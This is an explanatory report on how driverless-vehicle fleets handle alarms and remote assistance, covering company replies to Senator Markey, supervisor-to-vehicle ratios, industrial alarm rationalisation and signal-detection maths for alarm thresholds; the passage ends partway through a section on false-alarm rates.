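# Automating alarm handling in stages for fleets of driverless vehicles

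## How a few people support a fleet of driverless vehicles

A driverless vehicle steers, brakes and accelerates by itself, but the company that runs it keeps people at desks to help when needed. A robotaxi (a taxi without a driver) may come upon a road closure missing from its map, a police officer waving traffic through a red light, or a van unloading across its lane. Its automated driving system (the sensors, computers and software that do the driving) can then signal an operations centre, where a person looks at the scene and sends back advice. Waymo, the leading robotaxi company in the United States, had about 70 of these people on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026).

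An alarm is any signal from a vehicle or a monitoring system that calls for a response. The person who responds is a supervisor, though job titles vary. Waymo calls its supervisors "agents", and its competitor Zoox calls them "tacticians". Supervisors mostly give remote assistance, which is information or advice to a vehicle that continues to drive itself. As fleets grow, companies want each supervisor to cover more vehicles. One way to do this is to automate the responses to routine alarms, one class of alarm at a time, while people handle the rest.

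Much of the public evidence on this work comes from a single inquiry. On 3 February 2026, Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox (Senator Markey's office, 2026). All seven replied, but they gave more information about how the work is done than about how much of it there is. The replies are the companies' own accounts, and government-relations staff signed several of them.

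### The path of one request

Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, gave the most detailed account in Waymo's letter to Markey (February 2026). According to the letter, a vehicle in a situation that is ambiguous to its software sends a request whenever more context might help, even if it could confidently proceed without it.

Waymo's system then matches the request with an available supervisor who is certified for that type. Some requests are simple, such as checking whether a passenger is still in the car or whether the cabin is clean. Others require a path around an obstacle. Supervisors must pass a test for each type before they handle live requests, and their accounts give them access only to the tools they have qualified to use. The Event Response Team, a senior group in the United States, handles collisions, dealings with the police and towing.

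While the request is open, the vehicle keeps driving and making its own decisions, including whether to brake or swerve to avoid a collision. McNamara puts the average time between request and advice at "a matter of seconds". Transmission takes little of that time. The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines, where about half of the supervisors work. The supervisor spends the rest of the time looking at the scene and entering an answer.

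According to McNamara, the vehicle resolves the "vast majority" of its requests by itself before a supervisor has answered. He does not explain how, but a van blocking the lane might drive off, or a few more seconds of sensor data might make the scene clear.

If advice arrives, the software checks it against current road conditions and may follow, delay or refuse it. In a video published by Waymo, a supervisor suggests a route, but the vehicle waits because a cyclist is about to cross that route. Once the road is clear, the vehicle reverses to make space, the supervisor proposes rejoining the road, and the vehicle does so. The supervisor then returns to a common pool and takes the next request, which can come from any other vehicle.

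Other companies arrange the exchange slightly differently. A Motional vehicle typically stops or slows to a very low speed before requesting help. It sends a proposed plan with the request, and the supervisor can approve the plan or suggest another. May Mobility's supervisors approve or suggest manoeuvres that may take a vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. In both cases the vehicle makes the final check and can reject the supervisor's decision.

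When no usable answer comes, a vehicle brings itself to a minimal risk condition, the safe stopped state it reaches when it cannot go on. A Zoox robotaxi, for example, can pull over without a connection to the operations centre. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, gives the example of one of Aurora's driverless trucks leaving the freeway safely when nobody responds. If Motional's supervisors cannot resolve a situation remotely, the vehicle stays where it is and the company may send staff to it. A stopped vehicle can still obstruct traffic, as happened during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, when many vehicles needed help at the same time.

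### False alarms and misses

A vehicle sends an alarm to request help when the evidence of trouble reaches a threshold set by the system's designers. The lower the threshold, the less evidence is needed to trigger an alarm.

An alarm system can err by raising an alarm when no help is needed (a false alarm) or by failing to raise one when help is needed (a miss). Lowering the alarm threshold generally produces more false alarms and fewer misses, and raising it does the reverse.

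By these definitions, most of Waymo's requests appear to be false alarms, since the vehicle turned out not to need the answer. This is to be expected, because Waymo has its vehicles request help even when they could confidently proceed, a practice McNamara presents as an extra layer of safety. A request that the vehicle withdraws takes up a supervisor's time only if the supervisor has already started to study the scene. The "vast majority" in Waymo's letter includes these requests as well as those withdrawn while still in the queue.

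Misses are harder to deal with. If the software is wrong but has high confidence, it sends no request for help, and Waymo's supervisors do not watch vehicles for problems. Other signals can reveal some misses, but only after something has visibly gone wrong. Waymo's vehicles alert the operations centre when they detect a collision, and a passenger in a Tesla robotaxi can ask for help and speak to a supervisor over an audio link.

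### Watching, answering and remote driving

Remote staff work in one of three arrangements, which differ in who has to notice trouble and who controls the vehicle. Public discussion often treats all three as the same job.

In continuous watching, a person observes one or more vehicles throughout the trip and is responsible for spotting trouble. Traditionally, this person is a safety operator in the car. Tesla appears to have used another approach in Austin. In January 2026, Elon Musk announced that its robotaxis there drove without a safety monitor on board. Reporters then found that employees seemed to be following the robotaxis in other cars for the whole trip, according to Futurism, so each robotaxi still had its own observer.

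When a person answers on request, the vehicle has to notice the trouble and the person only has to respond. Waymo, Aurora, May Mobility, Motional and Nuro all describe their work this way. The companies' wording doesn't always distinguish this from monitoring. Zoox writes that its tacticians monitor the fleet, and then that they are not "in the loop" until a request arrives. In Peng, Lou and Wang (2025), *First Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call*, the chief executive of the Chinese company Pony.ai speaks of one person monitoring 20 vehicles, while the chief technology officer describes a service that responds to requests. The second description fits the numbers better, since a person who is busy for only seconds at a time can serve many vehicles without watching them.

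Remote driving means that a distant person steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle. Of the seven companies Markey asked, only Tesla permits it. Karen Steakley, a policy director at Tesla, wrote to Markey (March 2026) that a supervisor may take control only after all other options have failed and only when the vehicle is moving at 2 mph or less. The vehicle then cannot exceed 10 mph. This lets Tesla move a badly placed vehicle without waiting for someone to reach it on the street. Supervisors also have milder tools, such as a command that moves the vehicle a short distance forwards or backwards.

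Low speed matters because a remote driver sees the road after a delay. In 250 milliseconds, the longer of the two delays that Waymo reports, a vehicle covers about 1.1 metres at 10 mph and more than 7 metres at 65 mph. The driver's command then takes time to travel back. Such delays matter far less when a person only advises a vehicle that drives itself, because the vehicle checks the advice against the present scene before acting. Aurora also argues that leaving out remote control makes a truck more secure, because an intruder would have no such function to take over.

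Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a vehicle has stopped in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained supervisor can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, the company had never used the tool outside training.

### Four steps from watching to the remainder

The arrangements suggest an order in which a company can reduce the human share of the work:

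1. A person watches each vehicle and steps in when something goes wrong.
2. Vehicles raise alarms, and people answer every one.
3. Automation answers the routine classes of alarm, and people check samples of its answers.
4. People see only the remainder, the alarms that automation cannot settle.

At the second step, the vehicle takes over the job of detecting trouble. The later steps require alarm triage, which means sorting alarms into those that automation handles and those that a person must answer.

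Tiancheng Lou, Pony.ai's chief technology officer, told investors in the *First Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* that the company's vehicles no longer needed human support to read traffic police gestures, or to confirm a passenger's status or inspect the cabin at pick-up and drop-off. Waymo's supervisors were still checking occupancy and cleanliness in February 2026. A company can therefore be at different steps for different classes of alarm, such as the second step for blocked lanes and the fourth for cabin checks.

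In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual static obstacles. By March 2026 the share was about 6%, which the company credits to better lane changing and avoidance. Motional does not give the total number of interactions, so these shares don't show how its supervisors' workload changed. Suppose there were 100 interactions in 2022, 90 of them about static obstacles. If the other ten stayed constant, a 6% share would mean that static obstacles now produced fewer than one interaction and that the total had fallen by almost 90%. If the other kinds had grown from ten to 100, the share could also be 6%, but supervisors would have slightly more to do than before.

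Motional also writes in its letter that plans reviewed by a supervisor become training data for the vehicle, which is how human answers feed the next step. Sample checking is less developed in the companies' accounts. Tesla audits selected sessions every week, and Waymo's team leaders review sampled events with their staff, but both companies are checking answers from people. The third step requires the same checks on answers from automation.

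Companies sometimes describe progress in different stages. In Peng, Lou and Wang (2025), *Second Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call*, Lou describes three: cars with a safety operator on board, dozens of cars without one, and hundreds of cars without one that are open to the public. He places Pony.ai at the last stage in 2024, yet by the company's own figures it had one supervisor for every three vehicles early that year. A company can take operators out of its cars well before it takes people out of alarm handling.

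### Vehicles per supervisor

Companies and investors most often quote the ratio of vehicles to remote staff. WeRide (2026), another Chinese operator, reported in March 2026 that its ratio had risen from 10 vehicles per person in 2024 to 40, and listed the improvement under its operations in China. Pony.ai reported a ratio of 20 in the first quarter of 2025 and that summer expected to reach 30 by the end of the year. Lou said only that the ratio for remote and ground staff had "improved significantly" when the fleet was at 2,000 vehicles (Peng, Lou and Wang, 2026, *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call*).

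Waymo keeps its ratio of vehicles to staff on duty confidential. The Swedish trade paper Elektroniktidningen (2026) points out that the circulated figure of 43 vehicles per person comes from an industry newsletter, which divided the fleet by the number of people on duty. The same article reports that WeRide has one operator for every three vehicles in Saudi Arabia.

| Company | Date | Vehicles per person | Origin of the figure |
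|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | February 2026 | about 43 | Outsiders' division of 3,000 vehicles by 70 people on duty |
| WeRide, China | March 2026 | 40 | Company statement |
| WeRide, Saudi Arabia | 2026 | 3 | Elektroniktidningen |
| Pony.ai | First quarter of 2025 | up to 20 | Company statement |
| Pony.ai | End of 2025 | 30 | Company target |

These numbers measure different things. Pony.ai's is the number of vehicles that one person can cover. Waymo's is the number of people on duty, and its 70 include the Event Response Team, who spend part of their time on collisions and tow trucks. Covering one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees, so the total staff must be several times larger.

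The vehicle count is just as imprecise, because a fleet includes vehicles that are charging, under repair or parked for lack of customers. Waymo reports that its vehicles drive more than four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles in an average hour. If we assume they average 15 to 20 mph in city traffic, roughly 1,200 to 1,600 of them are moving at a given time. That makes 17 to 23 moving vehicles for each supervisor, about half the usual figure.

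Even a corrected ratio would not show how often vehicles send requests for help. None of the seven companies disclosed that rate to Markey, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* nevertheless treats the ratio as support for Waymo's claim that the software is in control the vast majority of the time, though it notes that the daily number of interventions is unknown.

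That inference is weak. Waymo provides more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 rides per hour for each supervisor on duty. If every ride produced one request that took 30 seconds to handle, each supervisor would be busy for 17 minutes an hour, and 70 people could manage the average load. If only one ride in 100 produced a request, each supervisor would receive one about every three hours, but the company might still keep 70 people on duty in case of a night with unusually many requests. The ratio would be 43 in both cases, though the second fleet would produce a hundredth as many requests as the first.

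The February figure is also becoming outdated. By October 2026 Waymo had roughly 4,000 vehicles and was reportedly planning for 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). At 43 vehicles per person, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 465 supervisors on duty at any time. Waymo expects to need fewer, because its vehicles make fewer requests per mile as the software improves.

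## Deciding what should raise an alarm and who should answer it

Before automating any responses, a company can reduce its supervisors' work by removing alarms that nobody needs to act on. Refineries, chemical works and power stations have done this since the 1990s and call it alarm rationalisation. None of the seven companies that replied to Markey describes a comparable procedure, so the best-documented method comes from these plants.

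Plants needed it because alarms had become too easy to create. Naghoosi (2011) explains in *Alarm Limits, Deadbands and Chattering* that control rooms had a small number of well-designed alarms until computerised control made new ones cheap to add. In *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates*, the alarm consultant Bill Hollifield says that an engineer can now give one temperature sensor a dozen alarms by ticking boxes, and that some plants produce thousands of alarms a day.

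The 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, which injured 26 people, showed the danger of giving too many alarms high priority. Adnan (2013) recounts in *Performance Assessment and Systematic Design of Industrial Alarm Systems* that two operators faced 275 alarms in the last ten minutes before the explosion. Because 87% of the configured alarms had high priority, the priorities were little help, and the operators failed to recognise a stuck valve.

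Three documents now guide the work. The International Society of Automation (ISA) issued the standard ISA-18.2 in 2009 and updated it in 2016, and it was also adopted as an international standard, IEC 62682. The third document is EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. It dates from 1999, and its fourth edition adds material on remote sites, according to Plant & Works Engineering's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024).

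### The test an alarm has to pass

In ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022), an alarm indicates a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". An event that requires no response should not raise an alarm, though it may belong in a log or on a status screen. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) accordingly treats alerts, events and prompts as separate functions. By ISA's test, a robotaxi that has already rerouted itself around a closed street should not raise an alarm for a supervisor.

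In a rationalisation, a team of specialists compares every existing or proposed alarm with the plant's written rules, then keeps, changes or deletes it. For each remaining alarm, the team records the threshold, the consequence of ignoring it, the operator's action and a priority. Processing Magazine's *From alarm floods to actionable alerts* frames the same requirements as four questions: what is wrong, what the operator should do, how quickly, and what happens if they don't. Priority expresses the urgency of the response, according to exida's *Get your priorities (distribution) straight*, and plants should use the higher levels less often.

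Reviewing every alarm takes a lot of work, so plants often begin with the alarms that occur most often. Hollifield writes that 10 to 30 individual alarms commonly produce 60–80% of all occurrences. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre, recommends a full review if fixing these alarms is not enough or the mix of priorities is far from its target. It also suggests replaying the past month or year of alarms to see what a proposed change would have done. A fleet operator with recorded requests could do the same.

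Hollifield says a full review usually cuts the number of configured alarms by 50–75%. His employer sells such reviews, and the figure does not show whether operators perform better afterward.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested alarm rationalisation in a simulated formaldehyde plant with 45 participants, most of them chemical engineering students. Of these, 22 worked without rationalisation and 23 with it. Error rates barely differed in the two easier scenarios. In the hardest, which included an alarm flood, the group with rationalisation made significantly fewer errors but adjusted the cooling system less accurately. The result supports rationalisation for floods in particular, but a simulator study of 45 people is a limited basis for predicting its effect on a fleet.

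### Benchmarks for alarm rates

The IChemE Safety Centre's guide collects the benchmarks from the three documents. All three include benchmarks for the average alarm rate and the mix of alarm priorities, while the target for time spent in alarm flood comes from the ISA and IEC documents.

| Measure, per operator | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in 10 minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
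| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Mix of priorities | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | No figure |

Naghoosi reports that under the ISA standard, an average of 6 alarms an hour per operator (about 150 a day) is very likely to be acceptable, and 12 an hour (about 300 a day) is the most an operator can manage. An alarm flood typically starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

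Real plants have often been far from these targets. Adnan cites a survey with averages of 36 alarms an hour in oil and gas, 48 in power and 54 in petrochemicals. In all three industries, 35% of alarms were high priority.

A plant can also meet the target for average alarm rate while its operators at times receive more alarms than they can handle. Hollifield describes a week with an average of 0.96 alarms per ten minutes, just inside the target. Two floods that week brought 118 alarms in 40 minutes and 134 in 30 minutes. If an operator can handle at most ten alarms in ten minutes, 182 of these 252 alarms probably went unanswered. Together the floods lasted 70 minutes, or 0.7% of the week, so the plant would also have met the 1% target for time in flood.

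### Removing nuisance alarms without moving the threshold

Many unnecessary alarms come from chattering, in which a signal hovers near its threshold and sets off the same alarm repeatedly. Across 15 improvement projects at power plants, Hollifield's company found that chattering alarms made up 52% of all alarm occurrences. Several methods reduce chattering without moving the threshold, which involves a separate choice between missed problems and workload.

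With a delay, the system raises an alarm only if the condition lasts for a set time. According to Naghoosi, the standards recommend 15 seconds for flow and pressure and 60 seconds for temperature and level. Hospital figures suggest that much shorter delays can help. In a set of 316,688 alarms from trauma resuscitation, a 2-second delay would have removed 25% and a 5-second delay 49%, according to *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023). These percentages cover all alarms, so they do not show how many genuine ones the delays would have removed.

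A vehicle's alarms often depend on a probability that its software updates continually. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019), a paper on alarms for business processes, describes delaying an alarm until a set number of consecutive readings exceed the threshold. Suppose a vehicle checks once a second for a blocked lane, and each reading has a 10% chance of exceeding the threshold when the lane is clear and a 90% chance when it is blocked. If one reading is enough to raise an alarm, false alarms come every 10 seconds on average, and a real blockage takes an average of 1.1 seconds to detect. If three in a row are needed, the averages rise to a little over 18 minutes between false alarms and 3.7 seconds to detect a real blockage.

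This calculation treats the readings as independent, but successive camera images resemble each other, so a wrong reading tends to persist and the real benefit would be smaller. Adnan analyses a looser rule that requires, for example, three of the last four readings to exceed the threshold, so that one reading below it does not restart the count.

A delay also holds back genuine alarms. The software company Hexagon advises great care with delays of more than 30 seconds to a minute, even for low-priority alarms. The delays used in plants are too long for a moving vehicle, which travels almost 170 metres in 15 seconds at 25 mph. A short delay looks more promising for a vehicle that has stopped. Waymo's vehicles resolve most of their requests before anyone answers, so waiting a few seconds could keep many of those requests out of the queue. The remaining requests would take a few seconds longer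 to answer, which is noticeable when the whole exchange takes seconds.

Setting an alarm to stop at a lower level than the one that starts it keeps small fluctuations from triggering it repeatedly. *OperAItor* (2026), a paper on AI agents for chemical plants, gives the usual rule, in which a high alarm with threshold L and gap h starts when the measurement reaches L and clears when it falls below L − h. If a vehicle's successive estimates of the probability of a blocked lane are 0.72, 0.66, 0.74, 0.68 and 0.71, a single threshold of 0.70 produces three alarms. If the alarm starts at 0.70 but clears only below 0.50, the same estimates produce one.

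A gap between the on and off levels does not delay the first alarm if the on level stays the same, but it makes false alarms last longer. Naghoosi calculates the share of normal time spent in alarm as p₁/(p₁ + p₂), where p₁ is the chance that a normal reading exceeds the on level and p₂ is the chance that it falls below the off level. If p₁ is 10% and the gap reduces p₂ from 90% to 50%, that share rises from 10% to about 17%. A long alarm can also hide a second event, because an alarm that is already on cannot start again. A delay before clearing has the same drawback, but it merges repeated alarms into one and, as Hexagon points out, adds no delay at the start.

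One cause often sets off several alarms, which the system can group together. If twelve robotaxis stop near the same fallen tree, the system can show the supervisor one alarm that lists all twelve. Grouping delays the first vehicle's alarm only if the system waits for the others before showing it. However, the supervisor could miss a different problem in a vehicle added to the group later, such as a passenger who needs help.

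Industrial plants change or silence some alarms according to what the equipment is doing, which Hollifield calls state-based alarming. A fleet could suppress the alarm for an unresponsive passenger when the car is empty, or postpone cabin checks until the passengers have left. This delays detection until the state changes. If the vehicle misclassifies an occupied car as empty, it will not raise the alarm for an unresponsive passenger.

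### A register of six vehicle alarms

The register below applies the plants' method to a robotaxi fleet. The times and assignments are illustrative, because the companies keep their operating procedures confidential.

| Alarm | Time available | Harm if answered wrongly | Can the vehicle wait safely? | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark traffic signal | About 30 seconds before a queue builds | Vehicle enters the path of cross traffic | Yes at the stop line, no inside the junction | Supervisor certified for junctions |
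| Blocked lane | 1–2 minutes | Vehicle moves towards oncoming traffic | Usually, but not on a fast road | Supervisor certified to suggest paths |
| Possible school bus | As long as the vehicle stays stopped | Vehicle passes the bus while children cross | Yes, if it has stopped clear of the bus | Supervisor, with a second one to confirm a "no" |
| Possible collision | Seconds | An injured person gets no help, or the vehicle moves and injures someone further | Only if staying put creates no new danger | Senior response team |
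| Passenger not responding | Under a minute | A medical emergency goes untreated | The vehicle can, but the passenger may not be able to | Supervisor with a view of the cabin and an audio link |
| Dirty cabin | Until the next pick-up | A passenger gets a dirty car, or a clean car goes for cleaning | Yes | Supervisor or depot staff |

Plant teams record what happens if the operator does nothing. A fleet also needs to record what happens if the supervisor gives a wrong answer, because the consequences can be very different. An unanswered school bus alarm leaves the vehicle holding up traffic, but if someone wrongly replies that there is no school bus, the vehicle may drive past children. Waymo robotaxis have driven past stopped school buses in Austin. The alarm is not very urgent, but it needs a careful answer. Its place in the queue should depend on its urgency, while the harm a wrong answer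 could do should determine who may handle it and whether someone else must check the answer.

Interiano describes Aurora's rule that a truck must stay safe even if no one answers. The rule would also suit a dark traffic signal, a blocked lane or a school bus, where the danger comes mostly from the vehicle's own movement. It is not enough when a pedestrian is injured or a passenger is unconscious, because that person needs outside help even if the vehicle has parked safely.

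Waymo separates the two needs when it handles collisions. McNamara told Markey that the company's vehicles pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not a person confirms it, and the alert should reach a supervisor in about 100 milliseconds. Pulling over automatically saves time, but it could make matters worse if someone is trapped against the vehicle, so the register should also specify when the vehicle must not move.

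Who should answer an alarm depends on equipment as well as skill. Motional told Markey in a letter that its supervisors can use only exterior sensors and cameras, not cabin cameras or audio. They could not judge whether a passenger was unconscious or a seat was dirty, so Motional would have to send those alarms to someone else.

A dirty cabin barely passes the plants' test for an alarm, since the response can wait until the next pick-up. A fleet operator could make it a depot task and keep it out of the alarm queue. The low stakes also make it an early candidate for automation.

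### How far the plant benchmarks carry over

The IChemE Safety Centre states that its figures apply to process plants with centralised control rooms and that other industries need to calibrate their own. The figure of one alarm per ten minutes is based on an operator needing about that long to assess the situation, act and see the measurement recover. Hollifield shows that the time needed varies widely even within a plant. When a tank with three inflows and three outflows gets too full, the operator has to check many possible causes and may manage only a few such alarms an hour. If a pump stops, the operator restarts it or starts the spare, and can deal with several such alarms in ten minutes.

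Many vehicle requests can be handled quickly. If each takes 30 seconds, ten requests in ten minutes fill only half of a supervisor's time, although the same rate in a plant would be at the threshold of an alarm flood. But after a collision, calls to passengers, police and a tow company could occupy one person for far longer than ten minutes.

A fast answer can still be wrong, though, because a supervisor starts each request with little context. A plant operator knows the tank, has watched its measurements throughout the shift and can see whether the action worked. A Waymo supervisor may never have seen the street before, and moves on to another vehicle after answering. Moving on saves the time that plant operators spend following up, but it also removes a chance to notice a mistake. Hollifield writes that diagnosis time depends on experience with similar situations, and a supervisor may have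 plenty of experience with blocked lanes but none with this street.

Alarm floods also differ between plants and vehicle fleets. When a plant unit fails, many alarms result from the same failure, and one correct diagnosis can explain them all. A power cut across a city also has a single cause, but each vehicle may be stopped at a different junction and need its own response. The 1% target for time in flood is also loose for public roads, because it would allow almost 88 hours of flood a year, during which stopped vehicles could be blocking junctions.

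The search for the most frequent alarms transfers more easily, but the ranking has to change. A plant has many individual alarms, each tied to a piece of equipment, while a fleet has a few classes of alarm that any vehicle can raise. An operator would learn little from finding that blocked lanes were its most common alarm. Ranking alarms by location or vehicle could reveal one badly mapped loading bay, or one faulty sensor, that produces dozens of requests a day.

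To replace the ten-minute assumption, a fleet operator could measure how long supervisors need to understand the scene and answer correctly for each class of alarm. Waymo already measures correctness and handling time, and trains supervisors with playbacks of real events. Testing supervisors on the same playbacks could show how their accuracy changes as requests arrive faster, which would give each class a limit based on measured performance.

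## Setting the alarm threshold

After removing unnecessary alarms, an operator must decide how much evidence of trouble should set off each remaining one. Trial and error is a poor guide because misses are much harder to count than false alarms. The operator can instead calculate the threshold using signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar. The calculation requires estimates of how well the software separates trouble from ordinary driving, how often trouble occurs and how serious each kind of error is.

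### Two overlapping distributions

Suppose a vehicle's software regularly reduces its sensor data to a single score, and a higher score means stronger evidence that the vehicle needs help. Scores vary even when nothing is wrong, because glare, rain or an oddly parked trailer can make an ordinary scene look suspicious. The scores from ordinary driving form a bell curve, and the scores from situations that need help form a second bell curve centred on a higher value. The curves overlap, so some ordinary scenes score higher than some real problems.

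The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). The arithmetic is simplest if the ordinary curve peaks at 0, the other peaks at d′, and both have a standard deviation of 1. If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the score is useless. If d′ is 3, they overlap only in their tails.

A threshold cuts both curves at the same score. The hit rate is the share of real problems that score above it, and the false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary judgements that do. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, a threshold t gives:

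- hit rate = 1 − Φ(t − d′)
- false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t)

With d′ = 3, a threshold of 2.5 catches 69% of real problems and raises a false alarm on 0.62% of ordinary judgements. A threshold of 3.5 cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.023% but catches only 31% of real problems.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. At one end the threshold is so low that the vehicle always raises an alarm, and at the other it is so high that the vehicle never does. Changing the threshold moves the operator to another point on the same curve, and only a change in d′ produces a different curve.

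### A fleet of 1,000 vehicles

A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each making one judgement a minute, makes 60,000 judgements an hour. If a vehicle needs help in 1 of every 10,000 judgements, the fleet has 6 real events an hour and 59,994 ordinary judgements. The results below assume d′ = 3. All these inputs are illustrative, since operators do not publish theirs.

| Threshold | False alarms per hour | Misses per hour | Predictive value |
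|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1,365 | 0.95 | 0.37%, or 1 real alarm in 271 |
| 2.5 | 373 | 1.85 | 1.1%, or 1 in 91 |
| 3.5 | 14 | 4.15 | 12%, or about 1 in 9 |

The predictive value is the share of alarms that are real. At a threshold of 2.5, the fleet catches 4.15 of its 6 events and raises 373 false alarms each hour, so the predictive value is 4.15 / (4.15 + 373), or 1.1%.

Few alarms are real because the base rate, the frequency of real events, is low. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.62%, most alarms are false because ordinary judgements outnumber real events by 9,999 to 1. Vehicles would have to need help about 90 times as often for half of the alarms to be real at the same threshold. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) describes the same problem in cars, where collisions are so rare that most warnings will be false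 even if the detector has a high hit rate and a low false-alarm rate. People may respond more slowly, or not at all, to alarms that are usually wrong, and the threshold calculation does not account for this.

### The rule for the cheapest threshold

The best threshold depends on the losses from false alarms and misses. Let p be the base rate, F the loss from a false alarm and M the loss from a miss. A score's likelihood ratio is how many times as often it occurs when a vehicle needs help as when it does not. Before the score is known, the odds that the vehicle needs help are p / (1 − p). Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds given the score.

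Call the resulting probability P. Staying silent then costs P × M on average, and raising an alarm costs (1 − P) × F. The alarm is the cheaper choice when P / (1 − P) is greater than F / M. Replacing P / (1 − P) with the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, and rearranging, gives the rule. Raise an alarm when:

likelihood ratio > [(1 − p) / p] × [F / M]

For two bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio at score x is exp(d′x − d′²/2). If R is the right-hand side of the rule, the best threshold is therefore:

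t = d′/2 + ln(R) / d′

Suppose a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms. R is then 9,999 / 1,000, or about 10, and the best threshold is 1.5 + 2.30/3, or about 2.27. The fleet would have about 700 false alarms and 1.39 misses an hour. The next table compares the total harm at this threshold with the total at the others, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 1,000. The last column shows how bad a miss would have to be for each threshold to be the best one.

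| Threshold | Total cost per hour | Cost of a miss that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2,317 | About 2,230 false alarms |
| 2.27 | 2,092 | 1,000 |
| 2.5 | 2,224 | About 500 |
| 3.5 | 4,163 | About 25 |

The total changes little between 2.0 and 2.5, so a small error in the threshold does little harm. The last column is useful to an operator that would rather not decide how many unnecessary requests a miss is equivalent to, because any threshold it chooses implies an answer. A company that settles on 3.5 because its supervisors can comfortably handle 14 false alarms an hour is treating a miss as no worse than 25 unnecessary requests.

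Under this rule, a threshold can be right even if its predictive value is low. At a threshold of 2.27, only 1 alarm in 153 is real. An alarm that barely crosses the threshold is even less likely to be real, with a probability of F / (F + M), or 1 in 1,001. Raising that alarm is still worthwhile on these assumptions because a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a look at an ordinary scene.

### What a better detector buys

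If an improved detector raises d′ from 3 to 4, a threshold of 3.5 still produces 14 false alarms an hour, but misses fall from 4.15 to 1.85. The old detector would need a threshold of 2.5 to reach 1.85 misses, and would then produce 373 false alarms an hour.

The operator could instead set the new detector's threshold to about 2.58, which is best if a miss is still as bad as 1,000 false alarms. This gives 300 false alarms and 0.46 misses an hour. With misses weighted this way, the total falls from 2,092 to about 760.

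The area under the ROC curve (AUROC), a common summary of a detector's performance, can hide such a gain. It is the probability that a randomly chosen real problem scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary scene, so it is 0.5 for a useless detector and 1 for a perfect one. Raising d′ from 3 to 4 increases AUROC only from 0.983 to 0.998, even though it cuts false alarms at the same hit rate by 96%.

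Detectors can catch very different numbers of hazards at the same false-alarm rate. *CUSP* (Kang and Seo, 2026) introduces an alarm for a wheeled off-road robot and compares it with nine existing methods at five sites that were new to all of them. The target for every method was ten false alarms per hour of normal driving. The new alarm caught 85 of 142 hazards that had made a person intervene, while the best existing method caught 26. At the three sites where a person drove the robot remotely, catching 30% of the hazards meant 30 false alarms an hour with the best existing method and 6 with the new alarm.

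Part of the gain came from combining evidence over time. CUSP adds up unusually high scores from successive images and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. When the researchers applied a threshold to each score separately, the same software caught 53 hazards instead of 85.

Averaging two independent readings helps because it multiplies d′ by the square root of 2, which would raise it from 3 to 4.24. The gain is smaller for successive camera images, because they resemble each other. If the random errors in two readings have a correlation of 0.8, d′ rises only to 3.16.

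### Lead time

An alarm that arrives too late to act on is little more useful than no alarm. Lead time is the time from the alarm until the trouble begins or someone has to act. Evidence of a hazard usually grows as a vehicle approaches it, so a lower threshold gives an earlier alarm.

Jones describes the resulting trade-off for collision warnings in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*. An earlier warning gives the driver more time to avoid the hazard, but it is also more likely to be unnecessary. The sensor may have been wrong, or the hazard may disappear by itself, as when a pedestrian steps back onto the pavement. Even perfect sensors would not prevent the second kind of error, because nobody can know at the time of the warning what the pedestrian will do.

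Xu and Sankar (2026), in *Evidence of Absence*, measured this trade-off with a system that listens for cars approaching from behind a building. They used recordings made at blind junctions with 56 microphones on the roof of a stationary car. The data included 42 hidden approaches and 41 recordings without one. The existing method they built on detected every approach, on average 2.29 seconds before the car came into view, but produced 350 false alarms an hour. At one setting, their version cut false alarms to 107 an hour but detected 88% of the approaches, with an average lead time of 1.69 seconds.

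Lead times this short give a supervisor limited help. Waymo's supervisors take seconds to answer, and a vehicle at 25 mph travels about 34 metres in three seconds. With two seconds of warning, the vehicle would have to slow or stop on its own and get advice afterwards. Alarms meant to prevent a stop need much longer lead times, which generally means accepting more false alarms or building a better detector.

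### False alarms per window, per trip and per hour

Researchers often report false alarms as a share of windows, the short stretches of data that the software judges one at a time, but supervisors experience them as a number per hour. Converting the share into an hourly rate requires knowing how many windows the software judges per hour and how it groups the resulting alarms.

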